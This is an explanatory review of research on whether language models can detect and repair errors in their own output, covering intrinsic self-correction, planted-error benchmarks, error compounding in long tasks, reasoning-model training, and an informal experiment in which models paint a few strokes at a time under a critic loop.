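# Can language models correct themselves when they see their own work in progress? Evidence from drawing, design and writing

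## What it means for a model to see and revise its own work

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step, the model takes in the user's request and everything it has written so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the end. It can produce essays and computer programs this way, as well as pictures and web pages, because code can describe shapes, colours and positions on a screen.

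Self-correction means that a model finds and repairs an error in its own output. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction and found that it worked well when the model received reliable information from outside, and that large-scale training for the purpose also helped. Several research groups had reported gains from simply asking a model to check its answer, but the survey found no study that convincingly showed a model improving its answers through its own comments alone, except on a few unusually suitable tasks. Self-correction therefore depends largely on what the model can look at and what it can still change afterwards.

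### Text in view, pictures out of view

A language model writing prose always has access to what it has written, since every new token depends on the tokens before it. Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser* that an ordinary language model cannot delete a wrong token and can only write more text after it. That text may correct the mistake ("no, that should be 14"), but the mistake stays in the model's input for the rest of the answer.

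Diab built small models that can move a cursor and delete text as well as write it, and trained some of them on examples in which a writer types a wrong token and immediately deletes it. When these models had just typed a token twice, they deleted the repeat with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87. They deleted a correct token with a probability of only 0.01 to 0.04. Being able to delete helps a model only with errors it notices, and these models rarely caught a wrong word that looked plausible.

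Drawings raise a different difficulty. Many models draw in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. In a drawing of a cat, a line of SVG may put a black circle of radius 6 at the point (140, 90). The model has those numbers in its input, but it has to work out from the other numbers whether the circle lands on the cat's face or beside it. The model can see the drawing only if somebody renders the code (runs it through a program that produces the image) and feeds the image back. It must also be a vision-language model, one that accepts images as input.

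A model can draw surprisingly well without seeing the result. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write code to draw pictures for 200 prompts. It met 83.0% of the items on their checklists without seeing the canvas, and 85.6% when it could see it. The checklists cover things like the requested objects, their number and their layout, so a high score is only weak evidence that a picture looks good.

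### One cycle of the loop

In one-shot generation, a model produces a whole result in a single pass, without seeing how any part of it turned out. It still counts as one-shot if the model plans at length beforehand. In a feedback loop, the model acts, receives the partial result, and uses it to choose the next action.

Suppose the request is for a sailing boat at sunset. One cycle then has four parts:

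1. **Act.** The model writes the code for a hull and a mast.
2. **Render.** An ordinary graphics program turns the code into an image. It makes no judgement about the boat.
3. **Inspect.** The image joins the request and the code in the model's input, and the model compares what it finds there with what the user asked for. The mast, it turns out, stands in the water next to the hull.
4. **Decide.** The model can move the mast, leave it and go on to the sail, throw the boat away and begin again, or declare the picture finished.

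*Render-in-the-Loop* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents such a session as one long sequence: the prompt, a first fragment of code, an image of the canvas, a second fragment, an image of the canvas with both fragments on it, and so on until the model emits an end signal. Without the images, the model draws without seeing the canvas, though the model, the request and the drawing language can be the same in both cases.

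A cycle can cover as little as one brush stroke or as much as a finished web page. For work on user interfaces, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page of advice for programmers, describes the cycle as "Implement, screenshot, compare, and adjust" and calls two or three rounds normal. Claude needs a browser or a screenshot tool to do this. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes most programming sessions in similar terms, with the model gathering context, acting, verifying the result and repeating if needed. Both pages are a vendor's instructions for its own product. They document how people now set up these loops but don't measure how much looking at the work improves it.

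### Its own text, a rendering, or a verdict

"Looking at its own work" covers at least three situations, and results from one do not carry over to another.

The model may simply get its own text back with a request to check it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model has no test results, search engine or second opinion and must rely on what it knew the first time. They ask why a model that can produce the right answer didn't give it at first. On a sample of 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of checking itself and 89.0% after two.

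A rendering is external feedback, meaning information that the model did not produce by itself. The graphics program worked out where the mast landed, which the model could have got wrong. But the model still has to recognise from the image that a mast in the water is odd. A loop built on renderings therefore tests how well the model spots errors as well as how well it draws, and a model that is poor at spotting errors may approve a broken picture.

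A verdict also gives the model a judgement of its work. It can come from a failed software test, a person, or a critic, which is another model (or a separate call to the same model) that judges a draft and identifies what to change. Anthropic recommends doing the final check of a piece of code in a fresh session, so that the assumptions behind the code do not affect the verdict.

Feedback on an answer varies greatly in how much it reveals about the correct one. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop the checking, so GPT-4 could not change an answer that was already right. Its score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, but this method requires having the correct answers, and someone who has them has little need for the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the general point that improvement with external feedback need not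 show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

### Noticing, locating, repairing, stopping

To improve its work through repeated revision, a model needs four abilities, and it can have one without the next. It has to detect that something is wrong, then locate the fault, which in a drawing means tracing a strange-looking leg to one coordinate among hundreds. It has to repair the fault without damaging the surrounding work. It also has to stop at the right point, or return to an earlier version when needed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) similarly divides the process into detection, localisation and correction.

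Early research found that language models were better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles and asked models to name the first faulty step. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting four words alphabetically. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes occurred, but GPT-4, the best model at the time, answered correctly only 52.9% of the time. When the researchers told models where the mistake was, the models could often correct it, and they changed few correct answers to wrong ones.

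Models can also struggle to fix their errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), two of the models fixed only about 17% of their wrong answers, even with guidance that drew on the correct answers, while guessing again at random would have fixed 33%. Whether these models noticed their own errors depended on the task.

Stopping tends to get the least attention, perhaps because it looks like doing nothing. When *Feedback Over Form* (2026) forced small code-writing models to revise every program three times, one pair of models broke more programs than it fixed each time, by margins of 6, 7 and 22. This is over-revision, which means editing past the best version, so that the last version is worse. The same kind of revision helped once a stopping rule kept the models from changing code that already worked. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that even when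 revision helps, each round gains less while the cost keeps growing at a steady rate. A stopping threshold did better than the usual fixed number of rounds. Going back to an earlier version also requires that somebody kept it.

### Steps a model can take back

Noticing that the mast is in the wrong place is of limited use unless the model can move it. In an SVG file, the model changes one coordinate and the renderer redraws the whole picture, leaving no trace of the old mast. On a flat canvas, the mast is a patch of coloured pixels. The model can paint over it, but the new paint has to match the water and any cloud the mast crossed, and each repair can introduce a new mistake.

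Some of the drawing tools that Zhou and colleagues compared let a model rewrite earlier work, while others only let it add more. With one tool, the model places rectangles, ellipses and lines one after another, and later shapes can only cover earlier ones. With SVG, it writes the picture as a whole document, and with the three-dimensional program Blender, every script rebuilds the scene. GPT-6 Astra met 71.5% of the checklist items with the stacked shapes and 83.2% with SVG. Its highest score, 85.8%, came with programs that paint onto a canvas that keeps every mark. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of permanence, because those programs can use curves, gradients and loops, which the stacked shapes lack. A program can also cover the entire canvas with one rectangle and start over, so permanence is often a matter of how much work a correction takes.

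An ordinary model cannot take back a word while it is writing prose, but it can change every sentence, including the good ones, when somebody gives it the finished draft and asks for a new one.

### Two calculations

The starting numbers in both calculations are invented, and they serve as illustrations only.

**One round of revision.** Let a share *a* of drafts be right. Revision breaks a share *b* of the right ones and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. The new share of right drafts is

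*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3, then 80 of 100 drafts start out right and 20 wrong. Revision breaks 8 of the 80 and fixes 6 of the 20, which leaves 78 right. The total falls even though the model fixes wrong drafts at three times the rate at which it breaks right ones, because there are four times as many right drafts to break. If *a* is 0.5 instead, the same rates raise the share of right drafts from 50% to 60%.

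Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the break-even point. Revision helps only if *c*, the share of wrong drafts it fixes, is larger than *b* times *a*/(1 − *a*), where *b* is the share of right drafts it breaks and *a* is the share of drafts that are right before revision. So *c* must be more than 4 times *b* when 80% of the drafts start out right, and more than 19 times *b* when 95% do.

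Measured results follow this pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared individual answers before and after intrinsic self-correction. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. On reading questions, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones and also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. The small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started with only about 17% of its answers right. The large model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points.

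The rates *b* and *c* depend on the combination of model, task, instructions and whatever the model gets to see, not on the model alone. In Reitich, when Llama 3.2 re-solved 500 arithmetic problems with a worked solution by another model, Mistral, in front of it, it fixed 32 answers and broke 114. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 and broke 10. Extra material can also do harm by itself. Revision broke 28 of 357 programs that already worked, and 100 when the reviser also received a helper text from another model.

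If each step in making a work has a 5% chance of spoiling it, and no damage is ever repaired, the chance that the work is still sound after 50 steps is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and note that a small improvement in the reliability of a single step allows a much longer run of steps.

Add repair, so that a spoiled work becomes sound again with probability 0.2 at each step. The share of sound works then settles where losses and repairs balance:

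0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8

When 80% of works are sound, each step spoils 5% of them, which is 4 works in 100, and repairs a fifth of the spoiled 20%, which is also 4, so the share holds steady. If all works start out sound, the share falls to about 81% after ten steps and then barely changes. A modest ability to repair raises the share of sound works from 8% to 80%, even though the model goes on making mistakes at the same rate.

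Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same kind of limit for repeated revision, and their formula fitted five rounds of intrinsic self-correction well across eight models. The limit does not depend on the starting point. If the revision from the first calculation is repeated, for instance, the share moves towards 75% whether it starts at 80% or 50%, so the same loop can improve a weak first draft and worsen a strong one.

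Both calculations assume that a work is either sound or spoiled, and that someone can tell which. But a drawing can be slightly crooked or beyond saving, and one revision can improve the sky while ruining the boat. Telling sound work from spoiled work is also easy for arithmetic but much harder for a picture or a story.

They also assume the rates stay constant. Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by having models keep a long running sum and planting wrong answers in the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect.

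The calculations also don't account for repairs that get harder with delay. A misplaced mast takes one correction while the canvas is otherwise empty. Once the model has added a sail, drawn the mast's reflection in the water and moved the sun to match, fixing the mast means redoing all of that too.

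## Catching an error in text while still writing it

Researchers first studied self-correction in text, mostly on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, because a program can mark the answers. In the early experiments, they let a model finish its answer and then asked it to look again. In later experiments, they planted a mistake in an answer the model was still writing. This is closer to what happens in drawing, where a model has to notice a bad line halfway through and carry on from there.

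### Asking for a second look

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model with three prompts, one to write a draft, one to give feedback on it, and one to rewrite it using the feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps alternate up to four times, and all the earlier drafts and comments stay in the model's input. The model gets no extra training, only a few worked examples of useful feedback.

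Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored about 20 percentage points higher on average with the loop than without it. In a conversation task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised reply to the original 74.6% of the time. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

The exception was arithmetic, where GPT-4's score on school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's did not change. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. The gains rose to 5 points or more when the model was told by an outside source which answers were wrong, so the difficulty was in noticing the errors.

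Huang and colleagues then found that asking a model to review its reasoning could make its answers less accurate. GPT-4 lost a few points on arithmetic, but weaker models lost much more. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds of checking itself. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

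The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In the first round, Llama 2's accuracy fell by only 4 points when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain why, but by 18.5 points when the prompt asked for "any serious problems". *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) cites this sensitivity in arguing that models can correct themselves when the prompt is unbiased and the temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words) is zero. But Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with three different prompts, and accuracy fell in nearly every case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, also found that models wavered on simple factual questions when asked to reconsider, though repeating the question reduced this.

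### Where the early gains came from

Some well-known studies from 2023 had reported large gains on the same kinds of questions. Huang and colleagues traced the gains of two methods, RCI and Reflexion, to oracle labels, meaning that the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, as in the GPT-4 test described earlier. This protects right answers and also signals to the model that an answer is wrong, which it could not work out alone.

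With an oracle, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without one it had collapsed. That gain requires little skill. Each question has five options, so if GPT-3.5 had replaced every wrong answer with a random option it had not yet tried, the first retry would have fixed a quarter of the wrong answers and the second a third of the remainder, or half in total. The score would then have been about 87.9%, close to the measured result, without the model ever finding an error.

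Self-Refine had a different weakness. In one of its tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 81.8% of the concepts in one pass, compared with 61.1% using the original prompt and the full loop. Running the loop on the better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. To avoid this problem, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses only generic feedback prompts when it runs Self-Refine as a comparison, because task-specific ones can inflate the results.

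Comparisons can also mislead if they ignore the number of model calls. A loop calls the model several times, so it should be compared with other ways of using the same number of calls. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions, using nine responses, they got 83.0% of the arithmetic problems right. A majority vote over nine independent attempts got 88.2%.

A much larger comparison two years later found better results for self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests 11 correction methods on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on competition maths from 75.1% to 81.8%. Access to outside information still mattered a great deal. Reflexion raised accuracy on school arithmetic by 3.4 points with external tools but lowered it by 18.8 points without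 them.

The biggest gain in CorrectBench was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The starting score was below that, which suggests that the first attempts also had a problem such as the answer format or too little room for working. A second pass could fix such a problem without the model noticing any error in its reasoning.

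Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and damage separately. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet right and wrong answers collected from different models, and had it check each answer by writing and answering questions about it. It fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. If it fixed and spoiled its own answers at the same rates as it did on each dataset, its GPQA score would rise by about 19 points, from 32%. On the other two datasets, where it started above 80%, it would gain about 0.2 points. The disagreement between the optimists and the sceptics may therefore be partly due to how hard the questions were for the model.

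### Planting an error in the model's own answer

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is designed to distinguish these causes by placing the same false statement in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the second case, Tsui inserts the statement as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

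The errors come from three sets of increasing realism. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, the second has 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes, and the third has 448 solutions with genuine errors made by language models. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

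Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.2% of the school maths problems when the faulty solution came from the user, but only 1.9% when the same solution was in its own reply. This relative drop, or blind spot, was 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training for reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot, 41.4%, but it also struggled with the trivial questions, correcting 99.7% of the errors when they came from the user and 42.7% when they were in its own reply.

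When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%, and success on the school maths problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the trivial questions, the planted sentence is already a complete answer, so the model is most likely to stop there. Adding "Wait" makes the model write more, and text that follows "Wait" usually reconsiders what came before. These figures come only from faulty answers, so they do not measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

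Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when they processed a user's error and when they processed their own. Shifting a model's activity towards the pattern for a user's error made it correct more of its own errors. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

The 64.5% does not measure how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use, because most planted errors are ones that the model would not have made. Tsui therefore also collected errors that small models had made themselves and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix many of the rest, and presenting an error as the user's does not provide that knowledge.

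Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, altered something in that opening, such as a decimal place or an operator, and the first model finished the solution without being told about the change. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B used 1.5 to calculate an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gave the figure as 1.2 and redid the step.

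The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved with and without the planted error.

| Model | School maths, no error | School maths, error planted | Competition maths, no error | Competition maths, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
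| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The larger ordinary models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, recovered on over 40% of the school problems without being asked to check their work. This is evidence against the view that such models cannot correct themselves at all. Still, one small alteration made them fail more than half of the problems they could otherwise solve. Silver and colleagues add that the planted errors may have been unusually easy to spot, since the models would rarely have written them.

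### Right answers that leave the error standing

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting anything. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separated three outcomes:

- **Self-correction:** the model points out the inconsistency and fixes it.
- **Silent bypass:** the model ignores the altered step and reaches the right answer anyway.
- **Error propagation:** the model builds on the altered step and gets the answer wrong.

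Researchers took a model's correct solutions, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, this produced 21,238 continuations.

Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a simple rule. They counted a wrong answer as propagation, words like "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, and the reappearance of the original value as bypass. This gave 38.7% bypass, 18.3% self-correction and 43.0% propagation. When they then used a language model as a judge, the figures were 45.3% bypass, 26.9% self-correction and 27.8% propagation.

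The rule counted some corrections the model had not made, because some of the planted sentences in the multiple-choice questions contained words like "actually". In arithmetic, the model often went straight to the right result without using such words, and the rule missed those cases. The judge's corrections raised the bypass rate on school arithmetic from 41% to 94.5%. The rule could classify only 59% of the continuations. Propagation probably made up such a large share of these because wrong answers are the easiest outcome to recognise.

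When Jia and Mu varied the judge's instructions, the share of right answers that it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. So they asked two people to label 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 97.4% of them, and on every case of error propagation. Their shared label matched the judge's on 76%, and in most of the disagreements the judge had chosen self-correction and both people had chosen bypass. The division between right and wrong final answers is therefore fairly reliable, but the 26.9% figure for self-correction is probably too high.

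A model counted in the earlier recovery rates may therefore have noticed the planted error, or it may have worked out the answer from the question and paid little attention to its own text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models often gave a correct final answer after errors in their written reasoning. One of its control tests hides the question, leaving the model with only the faulty reasoning. A model can silently bypass an error in a maths problem because only the final answer counts, whereas a wrong line in a drawing stays in the picture even if the model ignores it.

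Models relied on the faulty step more when the task was hard for them. For Gemma, the error spread to the final answer in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With altered numbers in long arithmetic expressions, the figure was 64.5%. The figure for the difficult reasoning tasks is the least certain, because human annotators found that errors spread much less often there than the official labels indicated. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. Errors early in a solution also spread more often (33.5%) than late ones (22.5%).

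The planted-error studies disagree widely about how often models recover, and the recovery rate depends on the planted error as well as the model. After a planted error in a school maths solution, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time in Tsui's test and about 88% of the time in Jia and Mu's, though both took their problems from the same source. Tsui used solutions that the model had not written, and kept only errors that led to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu changed one number or operator in solutions that the model had got right, and many of those changes may have been easy to ignore. The effect of difficulty is not consistent either, since the models that Silver and colleagues tested recovered a larger share of their normal score on competition maths than on school maths.

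### When the record is full of mistakes

A single planted error tests whether a model can recover, but over a long task mistakes accumulate. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, and each turn it adds the number for one word to a running total. This requires no planning and almost no knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet for Qwen3 32B, the best model in the first experiment, the chance of having every total correct fell to 50% in fewer than 15 turns.

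The decline could have happened because the input grows longer with every turn or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the experiment controlled the errors in the record. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors. They did worse at that turn as the record contained more errors, even though the input was just as long.

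Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total. They suspect that the same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples. Prompting the models to check their answers did not fully remove the effect, but deleting the earlier turns from the input reduced it. That remedy suits a running sum because the next step needs only the latest total, but a model making a painting has to see its earlier strokes to know where to place the next one.

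### Do better models make more stubborn errors?

Li reports that the most accurate of three models was the worst at repairing its own mistakes. All three tried the same 500 harder school maths problems, then received their wrong solutions back with a request to check them. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of the problems at first and fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and fixed 29.1%. Li attributes DeepSeek's lower repair rate to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

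The evidence is limited. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them, so its true correction rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also old by the time Li published in January 2026. The three models were also correcting different errors. The few problems that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong are likely to be the hardest in the set, which alone could produce the pattern. A fairer test would give all three models the same faulty solutions.

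Li's other results fit better with the rest of the evidence. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it fixed 29.1% of them when asked to check and correct them. A model can repair an error it never identified by solving the problem again. Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, based on their own guesses. Li reports that these hints hurt every model, but the paper's figures show DeepSeek improving from 5 repairs to 8. The other two models did worse, which is unsurprising if the hints pointed to the wrong step.

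*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that four older open models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located for them. The paper still concludes that the main obstacle is noticing the error during the reasoning. When the experimenters inserted expressions of low confidence into the text, the models abandoned faulty reasoning more often. The paper suggests having a separate monitor detect errors and the model correct them.

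### What training for long reasoning has changed

Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Much of their training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. That includes solutions in which it made a mistake and then corrected it.

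Ordinary training data contains very little self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of example answers. The typical example in the ordinary collections had none, while in two large collections written by reasoning models it had 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement showed up on maths problems even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so the training seems to have taught a habit of rechecking more than any new knowledge.

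Qwen3 14B shows the same effect without any retraining, because users can switch its reasoning on and off. It reached the right answer after 11.7% of the planted errors with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added. Across the reasoning models that Tsui tested, the blind spot was small, and in some cases the models were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

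Other experiments had similar results, with some exceptions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by only 7 points on school maths and 2 on competition maths after a planted error. QwQ 32B Preview, an earlier reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the school problems when it had written the opening itself, but 24.0% when another model had. Its rechecking seems to have depended on the opening being in a familiar style. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a small model trained on R1's output let through 16.8% of errors on the difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

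Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the reasoning Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to aim for the right answer. Or the model may work out each turn afresh, since its earlier working is no longer in the input and its new working does not refer to earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers without writing out its working, while GPT-5, with reasoning, managed 2,176.

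The broad conclusion of 2023, that language models cannot correct their reasoning without outside help, is therefore out of date, because reasoning models routinely do so while they write. The large blind spots and the spread of errors through a long record occur mainly in models that answer without this kind of reasoning. The objections to oracle labels, incomplete first prompts and unequal numbers of calls still apply to any new experiment. An extra round of checking after the answer may help less than it used to. Tie and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains for models with strong built-in checking and took considerable extra time.

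Planted-error tests have not covered the newest models. The experimenter has to write the beginning of the model's reply, which many commercial providers do not allow. The most recent models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and an updated DeepSeek-R1, date from May 2025, and even the studies from autumn 2026 used small open models from earlier years. The results also come almost entirely from questions with a known answer. Reinforcement learning can automatically reward correct answers to such questions, but the next brush stroke in a painting has no known answer to check it against.

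## Painting a few strokes at a time

Liam Laverty, a programmer, spent a few months getting language models to paint on a flat canvas, a few strokes at a time. Laverty's *Can a Language Model Paint?* (2026) presents the results and a gallery of the paintings. The experiment was small and informal. Laverty judged the pictures alone and did not repeat the runs. Two larger benchmarks from later in 2026 help test Laverty's explanations.

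### How the painting loop works

In Laverty's program, *paint-by-language-model*, the user names an artist and a subject, such as Claude Monet and water lilies. According to its documentation, a planning model then divides the work into stages, each with its own colours, techniques and aims. The program calls these stages "layers", but all the paint goes onto a single flat image of 800 by 600 pixels.

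A vision-language model then receives the current canvas and the instructions for the current stage. It proposes a few strokes, five by default, and specifies the position, colour, thickness and opacity of each. The strokes can be lines, arcs, connected line segments, circles or splatters, between 1 and 10 pixels thick. The model has no eraser or undo, so it can only paint over a mistake.

Once the program has drawn the strokes, a critic scores the canvas from 0 to 100 for likeness to the artist's style and progress on the current stage. The critic also lists strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, which the program uses to update a strategy note. In later rounds, the painting model receives the five most recent notes. The loop repeats until the model marks the painting complete or the run reaches a limit. After 20 rounds, a high enough style score (75 by default) can also end it.

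### The patchwork elephant

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 painted a patchwork elephant that was recognisable after about 300 strokes. Over the next 150 strokes, the model added fine detail, and the picture got worse. A black squiggle looked like a haunted face, a monkey had too many eyes, and the parts of a parrot didn't join up. At the default setting, 150 strokes take 30 rounds, so the model would have received the canvas about 30 times during those strokes.

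Laverty's explanation is that one bad stroke can ruin a promising picture, and that the model's attempts to repair it do more damage. This would be compounding error, where an early mistake makes later steps worse.

The program saves the canvas after every round, along with the details of each stroke, the model's stated reason for it and the critic's comments. These records show that the model could paint a recognisable elephant, and that the problems began when it kept painting after that.

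It is less clear whether the later strokes were repairs. A monkey and a parrot sound like additions, which would not fix a squiggle. The model may have been trying to turn stray marks into animals, in which case its stated reasons should include that. If they don't, it looks more like the model was over-revising, decorating a picture it should have left alone.

The stated reasons are also weak evidence of why the model chose a stroke. In the documentation's example, the reason comes after the coordinates. If the model writes its reply in that order, it fixes the stroke's position before it writes the reason.

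A single painting can't show what would have happened without the squiggle. One way to find out would be to restart the painting several times from the 300-stroke canvas and add the squiggle in half of the runs. The program can already resume an interrupted painting, so this should be fairly easy to set up. If the runs without the squiggle went wrong just as often, the squiggle would not be the cause.

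*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar failure without an obvious bad stroke. It gave 14 models a canvas containing a fragment of a drawing and asked them to turn it into something original. Claude Opus 5 usually placed its main figure within the first quarter of the rounds and spent the rest filling the background with texture. In one case, it finished a nesting bird early and then added rain for about 120 rounds, until the rain crowded the bird. Opus 5's drawings with more added ink tended to be less recognisable (a correlation of −0.48). Ordinary failure to stop could therefore explain much of what happened to the elephant.

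### Poor aim

Another possibility is that the model cannot place strokes accurately enough for fine detail. A 15-pixel error hardly matters on the flank of a large elephant, but it can put a monkey's eye outside its head. The picture would then get worse as the details got smaller, even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later strokes.

Earlier work found this weakness in older models. Vinker, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *SketchAgent*, gave GPT-4o an unfinished drawing of a house with five numbered points. GPT-4o correctly named the two points to connect but drew the line in the wrong place, even after several attempts. SketchAgent therefore replaces pixel coordinates with a numbered grid of 50 by 50 cells. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew on this grid, an image classifier recognised 23% of its sketches. The figure fell to 19% with a grid of 100 by 100 cells and to 14% with one of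 10 by 10.

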